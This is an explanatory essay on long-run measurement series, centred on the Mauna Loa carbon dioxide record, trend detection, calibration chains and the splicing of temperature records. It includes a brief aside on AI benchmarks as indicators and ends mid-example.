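# Long-run measurement series and how they make slow trends politically visible

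## What a long-run measurement series is, and how a trend becomes a shared fact

A long-run measurement series is a record of one quantity, measured repeatedly over years or decades in a way that makes values far apart in time comparable. Such series matter most for dangers that grow slowly, because people can notice a sudden one, such as a flood, without statistics. Carbon dioxide in the air rises by well under one percent a year, which no one can see or smell, and people can argue about the rise today largely because a few researchers kept measuring it.

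The best-known example comes from Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, where Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography began measuring carbon dioxide in March 1958. The first reading was 313 parts per million (ppm), or 313 molecules of carbon dioxide per million molecules of dry air. The average for May 2026 was 432.00 ppm, according to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026).

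The global temperature trend has been harder to establish as a shared fact. Research groups assemble the record, which goes back to 1850, from thermometers on land and at sea, and opponents of climate policy have attacked it for years.

The data on antibiotic resistance are messier still. Laboratories in many countries test bacteria from patients and report the share resistant to a given drug. But they test different patients for different reasons, and no single instrument produces the figure.

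### Why nobody can see a slow trend directly

The annual average carbon dioxide concentration at Mauna Loa rose by 0.9 ppm between 1959 and 1960, but two monthly averages from the early record could suggest a fall. *CO2 Atmospheric Concentration measured at Mauna Loa Observatory, Hawaii* (2007), a data file from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, gives 315.71 ppm for March 1958 and 313.83 ppm for October 1960. Plants in the northern hemisphere take up carbon dioxide in the growing season and release it in autumn and winter, so the value at Mauna Loa swings by about 5 ppm between spring and autumn, more than five times the year's rise.

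The usual way out is to treat each measured value as a sum of four parts, as Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, do:

measured value = level + season + trend + noise

Here is the sum for two months of 1960, in ppm:

| | May 1960 | October 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 316.0 | 316.0 |
| Trend | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Season | +2.8 | −2.8 |
| Noise | +0.3 | −0.3 |
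| Measured value | 320.0 | 313.8 |

The level is the height at which the series starts, here the average for 1959. The trend is the lasting change. *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026*, by Betts, Jones and colleagues, gives an average rise of 0.86 ppm a year for the 1960s. The season is the pattern that repeats every year. From 1959 to 1963, May averaged 2.8 ppm above the year's mean and October 2.8 ppm below it. The noise is whatever remains after the level, trend and season are taken out.

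Noise in a measurement series is not always measurement error. Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa rose by 2.97 ppm in 1998 but by only 0.92 ppm in 1999, according to NOAA's *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6*, and human emissions did not change nearly as much. Most of this unevenness comes from El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Betts and colleagues explain that El Niño tends to make tropical land hotter and drier, so that it absorbs less carbon. Someone tracking emissions would treat this variation as noise, while someone studying tropical forests would want to measure it.

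How long must a series run before the trend stands clear of the noise? The answer depends on three numbers: the size of the trend per year (ω), the typical size of the noise from month to month (σ), and the autocorrelation (φ), which is the degree to which one month's noise resembles the last month's. Autocorrelation matters because a run of high months looks like a trend. After n years of monthly data, the uncertainty of the estimated trend is about σ ÷ n^1.5, multiplied by √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)). Weatherhead and colleagues count a trend as real when the estimate is more than twice that uncertainty. To have a 90 percent chance of passing this test, the true trend has to be about 3.3 times the uncertainty. Solving for n gives the number of years:

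n ≈ (3.3 × σ/ω)^(2/3) × ((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))^(1/3)

Suppose the noise is 10 percent of the average value and the trend is 5 percent per decade. Detecting the trend takes 16.3 years if the noise is uncorrelated and 23.4 years if its autocorrelation is 0.5. With that autocorrelation and a trend of only 1 percent per decade, it takes 68.7 years, longer than any one scientist's career. Reducing the noise shortens the wait, but less than proportionally. With an autocorrelation of 0.5 and a trend of 5 percent per decade, halving the noise from 8 to 4 percent cuts the wait from 20.1 years to 12.6.

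Carbon dioxide is an unusually easy case. With noise of about 0.3 ppm and a rise of 0.9 ppm a year, as in the table above, the formula gives a little over one year, or a little over two if the noise is strongly correlated. This rough estimate fits the history, since Keeling had evidence of the rise within a year or two. Ozone over Tateno in Japan is more typical. The formula gives 13.6 years there, but a planner with only two years of data from which to judge the autocorrelation could only narrow the estimate to between 9 and 20 years. The formula also assumes a straight-line trend and an undisturbed record. A sudden jump, for instance from a new instrument, can increase the number of years needed by 50% or more.

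Gaps in a record also make its trend easier to doubt. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Keeling Curve Lessons* considers how the Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record would look if it rested on one field campaign every decade or two. A sceptic could then fairly ask whether the later points were comparable with the earlier ones, or whether the rise was due to chance. Few people raise these doubts about the actual record, because it has monthly values and shows a clear seasonal cycle.

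Human memory is a poor substitute for a measurement series. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analyzed 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 to see which temperatures made people talk about the weather. People remarked on weather that was unusual compared with the previous two to eight years. After about five years of repetition, an extreme that would once have drawn comment drew none. Posts were still gloomier in extreme weather, so people had stopped finding it odd without adapting to it. When the researchers applied this short memory to simulations of strong warming over the 21st century, the weather would have seemed cooler than normal in 26 percent of years, on average. Applying less than three years of posts to a whole century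 is a large extrapolation, and what people post is not the same as what they believe about the climate. Still, the basic finding gives reason to doubt that the public will notice a slow trend without help.

### Baselines, calibration and error

A baseline corrects for a shifting sense of normal. It is a fixed year or period with which every later value is compared. The difference between a value and the baseline average is called an anomaly. The Met Office's *2026 outlook* (2025) gives a global temperature anomaly of 1.55°C for 2024, relative to the 1850–1900 average. A different baseline would change that figure but not the slope of the curve.

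The choice of baseline can depend on other considerations, including political ones. NOAA's index of the heating effect of long-lived greenhouse gases stood at 1.56 for 2025, meaning the effect was 56 percent greater than in 1990. NOAA chose 1990 because it is the base year of the Kyoto Protocol, an early climate treaty, as the agency's text explains in Desdemona Despair's *Another record high for NOAA Annual Greenhouse Gas Index in 2025* (2026). There is no particular physical reason to start from that year.

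Calibration means checking an instrument against a reference of known value. The analyser at Mauna Loa measures the carbon dioxide in a stream of air as a voltage, which can't be converted to ppm without a reference. In 2006, according to NOAA, the analyser cycled hourly through outside air and three reference gases, each with a known amount of carbon dioxide. The operators could then work out the amount in the outside air by comparing its voltage with those of the reference gases.

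Calibration guards mainly against systematic error, which pushes readings in the same direction each time. Random error scatters readings both ways, so averaging reduces it. If single readings scatter by 0.2 ppm, the mean of a hundred independent readings scatters by only 0.02 ppm. Averaging can't remove the error caused by a mislabeled reference gas. If the label is wrong by a constant amount, the error shifts every value but doesn't change the trend. Slow drift is more dangerous because it creates a false trend. An instrument that drifts upward by 0.1 ppm a year adds a smooth, false rise of 1 ppm per decade to the record.

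The best protection against measurement error is a second group with its own instrument. NOAA has measured CO2 at Mauna Loa alongside Scripps since 1974, and *How we measure background CO2 levels on Mauna Loa* (Tans and Thoning, 2008) concludes from such comparisons that the accuracy is generally better than 0.2 ppm. The two programmes differed by slightly more than that for May 2026, when NOAA reported 432.3 ppm and Scripps 432.00 ppm, but both found a rise of 1.8 ppm over May 2025, as UC San Diego reports. A constant offset cancels out when one year is subtracted from another, so a series can measure change more reliably than the exact level. Comparing the two groups' results would not reveal an error common to both.

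A quantity is what an instrument or a count measures, and an indicator is a quantity that stands for something else, on the assumption that the two move together. The carbon dioxide concentration at Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, is a quantity that people use as an indicator for the whole atmosphere. The assumption holds well here. According to NOAA, the yearly growth at Mauna Loa typically differs from the global figure by about 0.26 ppm.

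Other indicators become unreliable once people have a reason to manipulate them. From the 1790s until 1917, France taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, which an assessor could count from the street to estimate the size of the house. Peasants responded by building houses with fewer openings. Scott (1998) writes in *Seeing Like a State* that the effects on rural health lasted more than a century.

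### What makes a number politically legible

Scott, a political scientist, took the word "legible" from reading and applied it to government. In his words, a state needs "a legible, bureaucratic formula which a new official can quickly grasp". From about 1765, foresters in Prussia and Saxony measured forests only by how much timber they would yield, and worked out tables that let an official judge a whole forest from his desk. Tax maps let officials assess fields in the same way.

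His book is mostly a warning. The tables left out grazing, firewood, undergrowth and nearly everything else that peasants and animals got from the forest. The state then replanted the forest to match the tables, and the second generation of conifers did badly. A measurement series carries the same risk, because it becomes clear by leaving out things that may matter.

Scott explains why an office wants such numbers, but the historian Theodore Porter better explains why opponents accept them. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter 1996), which restates the argument of his book *Trust in Numbers*, he calls quantification "a technology of distance". Strangers and rivals want rules that anyone can check, because they don't know and trust each other well enough to rely on judgement.

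Porter's main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. A 1936 law required the Corps to show that the benefits of a flood-control project exceeded its costs. Electricity companies and railways, which disliked the competition, challenged the Corps's sampling methods, freight forecasts and interest rates at hearings. They rarely won, but their repeated attacks forced the Corps to explain its methods in detail and make them more uniform.

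A trend is politically legible when officials, courts and voters can cite it and argue from it. This involves three separate achievements: specialists agree on the number, the public knows it, and a law or target refers to it. One does not necessarily lead to the next. The American benefit-cost ratio was in the law by 1936, but a few years later the Corps and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, were using different methods on the same Californian river and getting contradictory results, and specialists did not reach agreement until much later.

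Specialists agree on the carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa, and Scripps Institution of Oceanography, which runs the programme, calls the curve almost certainly the best-known icon of humanity's effect on the planet. Yet the 1.5°C goal of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, refers to temperature, and applying it requires a rule for reading the temperature series. Warming in 2024 exceeded 1.5°C, but that did not settle whether the world had crossed the threshold, because the threshold concerns long-term warming, which people typically take to mean a 20-year average, as the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre notes.

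Setting a target in a treaty does not slow the rise in carbon dioxide either. Betts and colleagues compared the Mauna Loa record with three scenarios that would hold warming to about 1.5°C. In those scenarios, carbon dioxide rises by 1.33 to 1.79 ppm a year during the 2020s. The observed average for 2020 to 2025 was 2.61 ppm a year.

### The AI terms

People are now trying to build series of this kind for artificial intelligence. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from rules that engineers write by hand. During training, a computer adjusts a very large set of the program's internal numbers until it does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them, for example by the percentage of exam questions a model answers correctly. Frontier AI companies are the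 few firms that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

A benchmark score is a quantity, and people quote it as an indicator of how well a model would do real work. It takes evidence to show whether the score is a good indicator, as it did with the French windows. Also, the companies that sell AI models hold much of the data on how people use them. Keeling didn't have this problem, since oil companies didn't own the instrument on Mauna Loa.

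### The steps, in order

The builder of a measurement series has to start by choosing a quantity and writing down what it stands for. The next steps are to define the quantity, set a baseline and a calibration routine, and plan to run old and new methods side by side when the method changes. An independent group should repeat the measurement. Data from many countries need common collection rules, and data from the industry concerned need to be checked. The builder then has to chart the series so that non-specialists read it correctly, find funding that outlasts a budget cycle, and, years later, assess whether any decision changed because of the series.

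## Choosing what to measure: the carbon dioxide record at Mauna Loa

In the early 1950s, carbon dioxide looked like a poor choice for a measurement series. Published readings ranged from under 200 ppm near the North Pole to over 350 ppm near the equator and in continental air. Most researchers believed the concentration varied greatly from place to place and showed no clear trend over time. Kurt Buch of Finland gave each type of air its own range, such as 150 to 230 ppm for high Arctic air and 320 to 370 ppm for tropical air. If he was right, finding a global rise of about 1 ppm a year would take a network of stations and a long time.

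Much of this variation came from poor chemical analysis and sampling. Keeling describes in detail how researchers found this out in *The Influence of Mauna Loa Observatory on the Development of Atmospheric CO2*. He was a party to the dispute, but later Swedish measurements support him. The implausibly low values stopped after Walter Bischof took over the Swedish measurements in 1959 and switched from chemical analysis to an infrared instrument.

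### A steady value every afternoon

Keeling started measuring carbon dioxide in 1955 at the California Institute of Technology, as part of a project on carbon in water. He froze the gas out of an air sample with liquid nitrogen and measured its pressure with a column of mercury, instead of using the standard method of absorbing it in a chemical solution. This was accurate but took over an hour per sample.

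Keeling sampled the air around the clock at Big Sur, on the Californian coast. Monroe recounts in *The History of the Keeling Curve* that the air held more carbon dioxide at night than by day, but the level returned to about 310 ppm every afternoon. Keeling found the same pattern in the rain forest of the Olympic peninsula and in the mountain forests of Arizona. The mix of carbon isotopes showed that the extra gas at night came from plant respiration. He found the rest of the explanation in a meteorology textbook. In the afternoon, turbulence mixes air near the ground with air far above it, so a sample taken then represents a large part of the northern hemisphere. At night the mixing weakens, and gas from plants and soil collects near the ground.

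In a later account, Keeling gave the steady value as about 315 ppm rather than 310. The exact level mattered less than how little it varied from place to place. He had worked in dense vegetation, where local disturbance should have been worst, yet his readings showed far less scatter than those of the Scandinavian teams, who had looked for open sites.

Their bad data also made it harder to argue for a better method. Scientists were then planning the International Geophysical Year (IGY), a worldwide research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Most of the planners who heard of Keeling's proposal for a costly new instrument thought it unnecessary, because carbon dioxide seemed to vary so much that ordinary chemical analysis would always be accurate enough. According to Keeling, some nineteenth-century chemists had made a similar mistake by claiming to measure to within 1 ppm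 and blaming the atmosphere when their results scattered. Measuring the same sample several times shows how much of the scatter comes from the method.

The trend-detection formula of Weatherhead and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much sooner the lower noise made the trend detectable. For uncorrelated noise, the formula is n = (3.3 × σ/ω)^(2/3), where n is the number of years needed to detect the trend, σ is the monthly noise and ω is the yearly trend. With a trend of 0.7 ppm a year, noise of 0.3 ppm gives 1.41^(2/3), or about 1.3 years, and noise of 10 ppm gives 47.1^(2/3), or about 13 years.

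These inputs are illustrative. The trend is close to the 0.72 ppm a year that Keeling later fitted to air from the American west coast for 1955 to 1962, but the 10 ppm is a round number used to represent the older methods. The calculation probably makes those methods look better than they were, because the formula treats noise as random, whereas two laboratories with different procedures can disagree by a fixed amount for years.

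A planner can also rearrange the formula to find how much noise a series can tolerate. If the noise is uncorrelated, the limit is σ = ω × n^1.5 ÷ 3.3. To detect a trend of 0.7 ppm a year within five years, monthly noise must be no more than about 2.4 ppm. To detect it within two years, the limit is 0.6 ppm.

### Surveys every decade or a continuous record

A wait of 13 years would not have surprised Roger Revelle, the director of Scripps. He and others expected the IGY to provide, at best, a reliable baseline for comparison 10 or 20 years later, once the rise was large enough to stand out. He therefore favoured large surveys of the air and the ocean, repeated every decade or so. The surveys also made good scientific sense because Revelle wanted to know how much of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels the oceans would absorb, and a mountain station could not sample seawater.

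Harry Wexler, research director of the US Weather Bureau, preferred continuous measurement. Early in 1956 Keeling suggested to him that an infrared analyser could run continuously on Mauna Loa, where the bureau already had a hut and was planning a larger building. Wexler decided in a meeting of about 15 minutes.

It was a gamble because Keeling had not been able to test the analyser, which was designed for industry and which its manufacturer did not claim was accurate enough. The reference gases needed to calibrate it did not yet exist. Wexler's best evidence was five days of nearly constant readings from 3,500 metres up in California's White Mountains.

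Keeling then took a job at Scripps, which made Revelle his boss. Revelle wanted the ship and aircraft sampling to come first, and he withheld his signature on Keeling's travel orders for Hawaii. In the end Wexler sent the meteorologist Ben Harlin, who set up the analyser in March 1958 without Keeling.

The case for a continuous record rests partly on the weaknesses of a sparse one. According to the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, a few points might differ by chance or because the methods had changed. Seasonal variation is another problem. If two perfectly accurate surveys had been made at Mauna Loa in May 1960 and October 1970, the seasonal swing would have hidden 5.6 ppm of the increase between them, which would have been about 7.3 ppm at a growth rate of 0.7 ppm a year. Surveying in the same month both times avoids this, but only a planner who knows that the season matters would think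 to do it. Before 1958 the published evidence on the seasonal cycle was poor, and the European data put the peak in January instead of May.

Keeling later tried to use his own samples from 1955 and 1956 as a baseline of the kind Revelle had in mind. By then he could compare them with continuous records from Mauna Loa and from the Scripps pier at La Jolla, and he rejected four early values as probably contaminated. Some came from a public campground at Big Sur, where car exhaust may have added several ppm, but for others he could find no obvious cause. He thought the remaining values from those two years might still be as much as 1 ppm too high. Although Keeling was careful and his method was excellent, his baseline was doubtful, and he needed the continuous records to identify which values were suspect.

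### The site, the analyser and the rejected hours

The observatory stands 3,400 metres above sea level on the north slope of an active volcano, surrounded by miles of bare lava. On most nights, air flows down the slope and the readings are steady. During the day, air rises from the forests below, where plants have removed some of the carbon dioxide. The reading falls by about 1 ppm on average between noon and early evening, and by up to 5 ppm in summer. Volcanic vents about 4 km upslope sometimes release carbon dioxide at night, causing irregular bursts in the record.

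Visitors also disturbed the measurements. In *Atmospheric carbon dioxide variations at Mauna Loa Observatory, Hawaii*, Keeling, Bacastow and colleagues (1976) found that large midday peaks became much more common around the time a paved road reached the observatory in July 1969. An open house in January 1971 produced especially clear peaks. Large peaks became rarer after March 1971, when a locked gate closed the road half a kilometre from the air intakes, although a long eruption of the nearby volcano Kilauea ended at almost the same time.

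The original analyser measured how strongly the carbon dioxide in a stream of air absorbed infrared light. Every 20 minutes a reference gas replaced the air for 10 minutes. Staff compared each reference gas 20 or 30 times with longer-lasting standards at the observatory, and 30 times with similar standards at Scripps, partly before and partly after its use. Those standards were calibrated against a set of gases that Scripps had measured with a manometer, the kind of pressure gauge Keeling had used for his first samples. A single comparison of air with a reference gas had a typical error of 0.3 ppm, and random error in the daily averages was below 0.1 ppm.

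NOAA, which runs its own series at the site, replaced its infrared instrument in April 2019. *How CO2 is Measured* (Tans and Thoning 2008, last updated 2020) explains that the new instrument bounces laser light between mirrors and times how quickly the light fades. To check the calibration, the system also measures two "target" gases as if their contents were unknown. If the result differs from the known value, something has gone wrong. The target checks run every 11 hours, so they gradually move through the day and can reveal a fault that appears only at certain hours.

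Before the air reaches the analyser, it passes through a cold trap that freezes out the water vapour, which would otherwise dilute the other gases. Air with 413 ppm of carbon dioxide when dry has only 400.6 ppm when water vapour makes up 3 percent of it. A definition that didn't specify dry air could therefore create a false change of 12 ppm, more than the real rise during the 1960s.

NOAA then decides which hours represent air from a wide region. It rejects an hour if the five-minute averages scatter by more than 0.30 ppm, which suggests a nearby source such as a vent. It rejects hours between 11 am and 7 pm because air rises from the forests then. It also rejects most hours that differ from the previous hour by more than 0.25 ppm, and hours that pass these tests but have too few other good hours around them. In 2014, 3,323 of 8,760 hours passed, or 38 percent. Another 10 percent had no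 valid air measurement, and the screening rules removed the rest.

The rules exclude more than half the hours in a year, based on the time of day and how steady the readings are, not on whether the carbon dioxide level is high or low. NOAA keeps the rejected hours in its data files, with a letter showing why each one failed, so critics who suspect it of picking convenient data can apply different rules. Scripps uses different rules, as well as a different analyser and calibration scale, yet from 1974 to 2019 its monthly averages differed from NOAA's by only 0.07 ppm on average.

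### What the record showed

On its first day, the analyser at Mauna Loa gave a reading within 1 ppm of the value Keeling had told Harlin to expect. Keeling later called this an accident, because the level happened to be typical for March. The concentration rose in April and May, then a power failure stopped the instrument for several weeks, and in July the reading was below the March value. Keeling began to worry that the concentration would be "hopelessly erratic". From November it climbed month after month, and in the second year the pattern repeated almost exactly, showing that the variation was seasonal.

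The first published results came from analysers in Hawaii, California and Antarctica and from air collected in flasks on aircraft, on ships and at polar stations. In *The Concentration and Isotopic Abundances of Carbon Dioxide in the Atmosphere*, Keeling (1960) reported that the seasonal swing grew larger towards the north and that the southern data showed none. The carbon isotopes suggested that land plants caused the swing. Much of the evidence for the geographical pattern came from the flask sampling that Revelle had wanted.

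The same paper reported that wherever the data covered more than a year, the average was higher in the second year than in the first. The increase was about 1.3 ppm a year at the South Pole and between 0.5 and 1.2 ppm over the North Pacific.

Detecting the rise was quicker than measuring its size. The South Pole figure nearly matched the 1.4 ppm a year expected if all the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels stayed in the air, which would have meant that the oceans were absorbing almost none. Keeling warned that the record was too short to settle this. By early 1962 he could calculate that only about half was staying in the air. A decision that depends on the rate of change, and not just its direction, therefore needs a longer record than the formula suggests.

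The rise has since sped up. It averaged 0.86 ppm a year in the 1960s, 1.58 in the 1980s and 2.41 in the 2010s, according to Betts and colleagues. The average for 2025 was 427.0 ppm, up 2.68 ppm from 2024. The increase from 2023 to 2024 was 3.58 ppm, the largest on record. The Met Office's *Strong El Niño drives 2027 CO₂ rise towards record levels* (2026) forecasts another unusually large rise in 2027. Single months are a poor guide to the pace. For example, NOAA's *Trends in CO2* gives 429.12 ppm for July 2026, only 1.25 ppm more than in July 2025.

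### What makes a good quantity

Carbon dioxide turned out to be an excellent choice, for reasons that can help in judging other candidates. One is that it is close to the cause of the harm. It traps heat, and its rise closely follows the burning of fossil fuels. Scripps Institution of Oceanography can reproduce the curve well by assuming that 57 percent of fossil-fuel emissions remain in the air. Scripps chose that percentage to match the two ends of the record, so the match there isn't evidence for the assumption, but the assumption also reproduces how the curve steepens in between.

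Precision matters only relative to the trend, so the useful figure is σ/ω, the number of years the trend takes to equal the typical monthly noise. This is about 0.4 years for carbon dioxide, using the illustrative figures above, and about 10 years for the ozone record at Tateno. A better instrument would help little at a site where most of that noise is real variation in the air.

Carbon dioxide concentration is also a single number, whereas an index combines several measurements and has to give each one a weight. Opponents can dispute the weights even when they accept all the measurements.

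Because the atmosphere mixes carbon dioxide so well, its concentration is nearly the same everywhere. Enerdata's *WMO reports record greenhouse gas concentrations in 2025* (2026) gives a global average of 426.8 ppm for 2025, based on 179 stations in the World Meteorological Organization's network. The figure for Mauna Loa alone was 427.0 ppm. One mountain could therefore represent the whole planet, but its record can't show who is responsible for the rise. A country that halves its emissions will not see the result in the Mauna Loa record. Even the worldwide fall in emissions during the 2020 pandemic is hard to see there, though Betts and colleagues find a temporary slowing in the rise after removing the effects of El Niño.

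The last advantage is that the quantity is hard to manipulate. A government or company can't lower the concentration by reclassifying something or filling in a form differently. Someone could tamper with an instrument or its data, but the second group on the mountain and researchers at stations elsewhere would probably notice.

The carbon dioxide record doesn't measure damage such as floods, poor harvests or deaths, and converting ppm into degrees of warming requires a climate model. The record also leaves out methane and the other greenhouse gases. In the 1970s, Keeling called the rise in carbon dioxide unquestionable but treated the danger from warming as a separate question, on which he cited what "many scientists now claim". A critic could accept every point on his curve and still deny that it was a reason to burn less coal. Answering that critic required evidence of warming and its effects,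 and the temperature record was much harder to put together than the carbon dioxide record.

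## Keeping a series comparable when methods change

A series that runs for decades outlasts its instruments. Analysers fail, reference gases run out, and weather stations move. Any of these can cause a break in the series, a jump that comes from the change of method rather than from the thing measured.

In the standard procedure, the operator first ties every reading to a maintained reference. Before retiring a method, the operator runs it alongside the new one for a period, then estimates the average difference between them (the offset) and the uncertainty of that estimate. The operator then adjusts one stretch of data by the offset and joins the two stretches into one series. The operator publishes both the raw and adjusted readings, and recomputes past values if the reference later turns out to be wrong.

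### The chain of reference gases

The reference standards for carbon dioxide are cylinders of air. NOAA has run the World Meteorological Organization's central calibration laboratory since 1995, when it took over from Scripps. NOAA's 19 primary standards, which cover 250 to 800 ppm, are at the top of the calibration chain. Every two or three years the laboratory measures them with a manometer, freezing the carbon dioxide out of the air as Keeling did. It calculates the concentration from the pressure, temperature and volume of the air in a large vessel and of the carbon dioxide in a small one, so this step needs no other reference gas.

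Every measurement uses up some gas, so NOAA makes its primary standards last by using them only to calibrate secondary standards. These calibrate the tertiary standards that go to Mauna Loa and to laboratories abroad. The chain has to be very accurate because researchers use small differences between stations to infer where carbon dioxide enters and leaves the air. The network's goal is agreement within 0.1 ppm in the northern hemisphere and 0.05 ppm in the southern.

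A calibration scale is the set of values assigned to the primary standards. *Revision of the World Meteorological Organization Global Atmosphere Watch (WMO/GAW) CO2 calibration* (Hall, Crotwell and colleagues, 2021) explains why NOAA replaced the X2007 scale with X2019. The manometer results contained two errors. The software corrected for the non-ideal behaviour of carbon dioxide using a temperature 10 degrees too high, which made results near 400 ppm about 0.03 ppm too low. Rubber seals in the small vessel also absorbed some of the gas. In one run, the apparent concentration fell by 0.0074 ppm a minute. The operators had taken their value about 19.5 minutes after the gas began to warm, so the loss came to 0.14 ppm.

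Because the laboratory had kept the pressure and temperature files, the team could correct 93 percent of the original records, going back to 1996. The new scale is 0.18 ppm higher at 400 ppm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which makes reference gases by weighing their ingredients, had earlier found NOAA's values 0.19 ppm lower than its own. On the new scale, the average difference was zero, give or take 0.03 ppm.

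For existing data, Hall and colleagues give an approximate conversion, in ppm:

X2019 = 1.00079 × X2007 − 0.142

The constant doesn't affect the trend, so the revision makes any rise only 0.079 percent larger, turning 100 ppm into 100.08 ppm. The previous revision changed the trend more. According to NOAA's change log, the 2011 move of older data to X2007 raised values from the 1980s by about 0.2 ppm but left those for 2006 unchanged. This reduced the rise between 1985 and 2006, roughly 36 ppm, by about 0.2 ppm.

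NOAA still prefers laboratories to recompute their records from raw data rather than use the formula, because the old scale also contained clerical mistakes. Someone had entered the value of one primary standard as 389.55 ppm instead of 389.64. One secondary standard drifted upwards by about 0.2 ppm in two years and nobody updated its value, and this biased calibrations from January 2008 to September 2009. The formula carries these mistakes into the new scale. In NOAA's own atmospheric records, it would have caused an average error of 0.03 ppm, and up to 0.09 ppm in some years.

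Switching scales can itself create a break in a series if a laboratory converts only part of its record. NOAA therefore asked laboratories to keep each record on one clearly labelled scale, and continued calculating X2007 values until the end of 2022 to give them time to convert. The exact conversion for some archived data is unknown because NOAA did not rigorously document its scales before X2007.

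Running old and new instruments side by side can reveal errors in the reference standards. When NOAA switched from infrared to laser instruments for calibrating tertiary standards, it ran both for about 12 months. On the X2007 scale, the difference between them varied with concentration, so subtracting one average offset would have left errors at both ends of the range. Most of the disagreement disappeared on the X2019 scale, because the main cause had been the values assigned to the standards. Adjusting the instruments to agree before finding that cause would have hidden it.

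A series also needs a separate check for ordinary mistakes. In November 2008, NOAA posted an October value for Mauna Loa that was about 1.5 ppm too high, because the calculation used reference values from its observatory in Alaska. Staff noticed the error when the analyser's readings suddenly differed from measurements of air samples sent in flasks to a laboratory in Colorado.

### Bridging the eruption gaps

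Mauna Loa erupted on 25 March 1984, and lava cut the observatory's power line the next day. Nickerson (1986) reports in *Geophysical Monitoring for Climatic Change No. 13* that NOAA's carbon dioxide record stopped until a generator arrived on 28 April. Staff took some air samples in flasks, but volcanic gas covered much of the island, so the samples were of doubtful value. Monroe recounts in *Historic Keeling Curve Observation Interrupted by Volcanic Eruption* that Scripps lost its readings for almost the same period. Having two groups on the mountain guarded against a faulty instrument, but both depended on the same power line.

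NOAA usually fills a missing month by removing the average seasonal cycle, drawing a straight line across the gap and adding the seasonal cycle back. DataHub reproduces this method in its copy of the data. It works well for carbon dioxide because the trend and the seasonal cycle are both so regular. A filled value adds no new evidence, so anyone testing for an unusual month should leave it out.

After the eruption, gas from the volcano also disturbed the record more often, on 25 days in August 1984 compared with 4 in January, so NOAA had to screen out much more data.

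The eruption of November 2022 cut the power again, and this time both groups moved. NOAA restarted measurements on 8 December on Maunakea, a volcano about 21 miles to the north, and Scripps followed on 14 December. Monroe's *Update on CO2 readings commencing at Maunakea* describes a nearly identical analyser and the same data processing, which removed two possible sources of a break in the series. The change of site could still introduce one, because Maunakea's summit station is about 800 metres higher, and the two sites had no earlier overlapping measurements from which to work out an offset.

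Scripps therefore made the overlap afterwards, by keeping the Maunakea analyser running when it resumed measurements at Mauna Loa in March 2023. It planned at least a full year of parallel measurements. For May 2023, UC San Diego gives 423.83 ppm at Maunakea and 423.78 ppm at Mauna Loa. These values are close, but the gap ran from December to February, and the May offset may not apply in winter. *Results from a Year of Continuous CO2 Records at Mauna Loa, and Maunakea*, by Lueker, Walker and colleagues, reports differences related to season and altitude. In the copy at VizHub, the Scripps data file labels the months filled with Maunakea data with a station code, so users can remove them.

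### A splice worked through

In an invented example, a weather station used an old thermometer from 2001 to 2011 and a new one from 2010 to 2020, so both ran for the 24 months of 2010 and 2011. The spliced series uses the old readings through the end of 2010 and the new ones after that, ten years of each. The true warming is 0.20°C per decade.

During the 24-month overlap, the new thermometer reads 0.20°C lower on average, and the monthly differences have a standard deviation of 0.25°C. If the months were independent, the standard error of the offset would be 0.25 ÷ √24, or 0.05°C. But differences between instruments often persist from one month to the next. An autocorrelation of 0.5 multiplies the standard error by √(1.5/0.5), or 1.73, which gives 0.09°C.

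A step in the middle of a record changes the fitted straight-line trend by 1.5 times the step divided by the length of the record. Here are the effects:

| | Calculation | Effect on trend, °C per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the offset in | 1.5 × −0.20 ÷ 2 decades | −0.15 |
| Standard error after adjustment | 1.5 × 0.09 ÷ 2 decades | ±0.07 |

Without the adjustment, the station would show warming of only 0.05°C per decade, a quarter of the true figure. The adjustment brings the best estimate back to 0.20°C, but uncertainty in the splice alone leaves a 95 percent range of about 0.07 to 0.33°C. A chart that shows the adjusted line without this range makes the record look more precise than it is.

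Doubling the overlap to four years would reduce the error from 0.07 to about 0.05°C per decade, and halving the error would take an eight-year overlap. It is therefore worth making the two instruments agree more closely before the overlap begins, for instance by putting them in the same kind of shelter. The overlap should also cover whole years, because an offset caused by sunshine will differ between summer and winter.

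### Thermometers without an overlap

For most of the temperature record, nobody planned an overlap between old and new methods, so climatologists have to find the breaks afterwards and adjust the data to remove them. This process is called homogenisation.

Sailors used to measure sea temperature by hauling up a bucket of water and putting a thermometer in it. The water lost heat on deck, mainly by evaporation, so the readings were too low. Later ships measured the water taken in to cool the engines, and these readings tended to be too high. During the Second World War, many of the readings came from American ships that used engine intakes. When British ships with buckets returned to the data in 1945, the unadjusted global average fell suddenly by about 0.3°C. In 2008, David Thompson and colleagues traced the drop to this change. Researchers estimate the bucket error from the physics of heat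 loss and from trials with real buckets. Drifting buoys, which now supply most of the readings, give temperatures about 0.1°C cooler than ships do. Researchers can compare the two directly because ships and buoys often measure nearby water at about the same time.

On land, the hour at which an observer reads the thermometer can affect the temperature record. A traditional maximum thermometer holds the highest temperature since its last reset. Suppose an observer resets it at 5 pm on a hot Monday, when the air is still 34°C, and Tuesday reaches only 27°C. The thermometer will show 34°C for Tuesday as well, so the hot day counts twice. Morning resets can count cold nights twice in the same way. Many American volunteers switched from afternoon to morning readings during the twentieth century, which produced a false cooling in the record. Researchers can estimate its size by comparing the averages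 that each reset time would give at stations with hourly data.

Station moves are harder to correct in this way, because every move is different. The usual remedy is to compare each station with its neighbours. Stations in the same region share most of their weather, so subtracting one record from another removes much of the noise. Take three stations, A, B and C:

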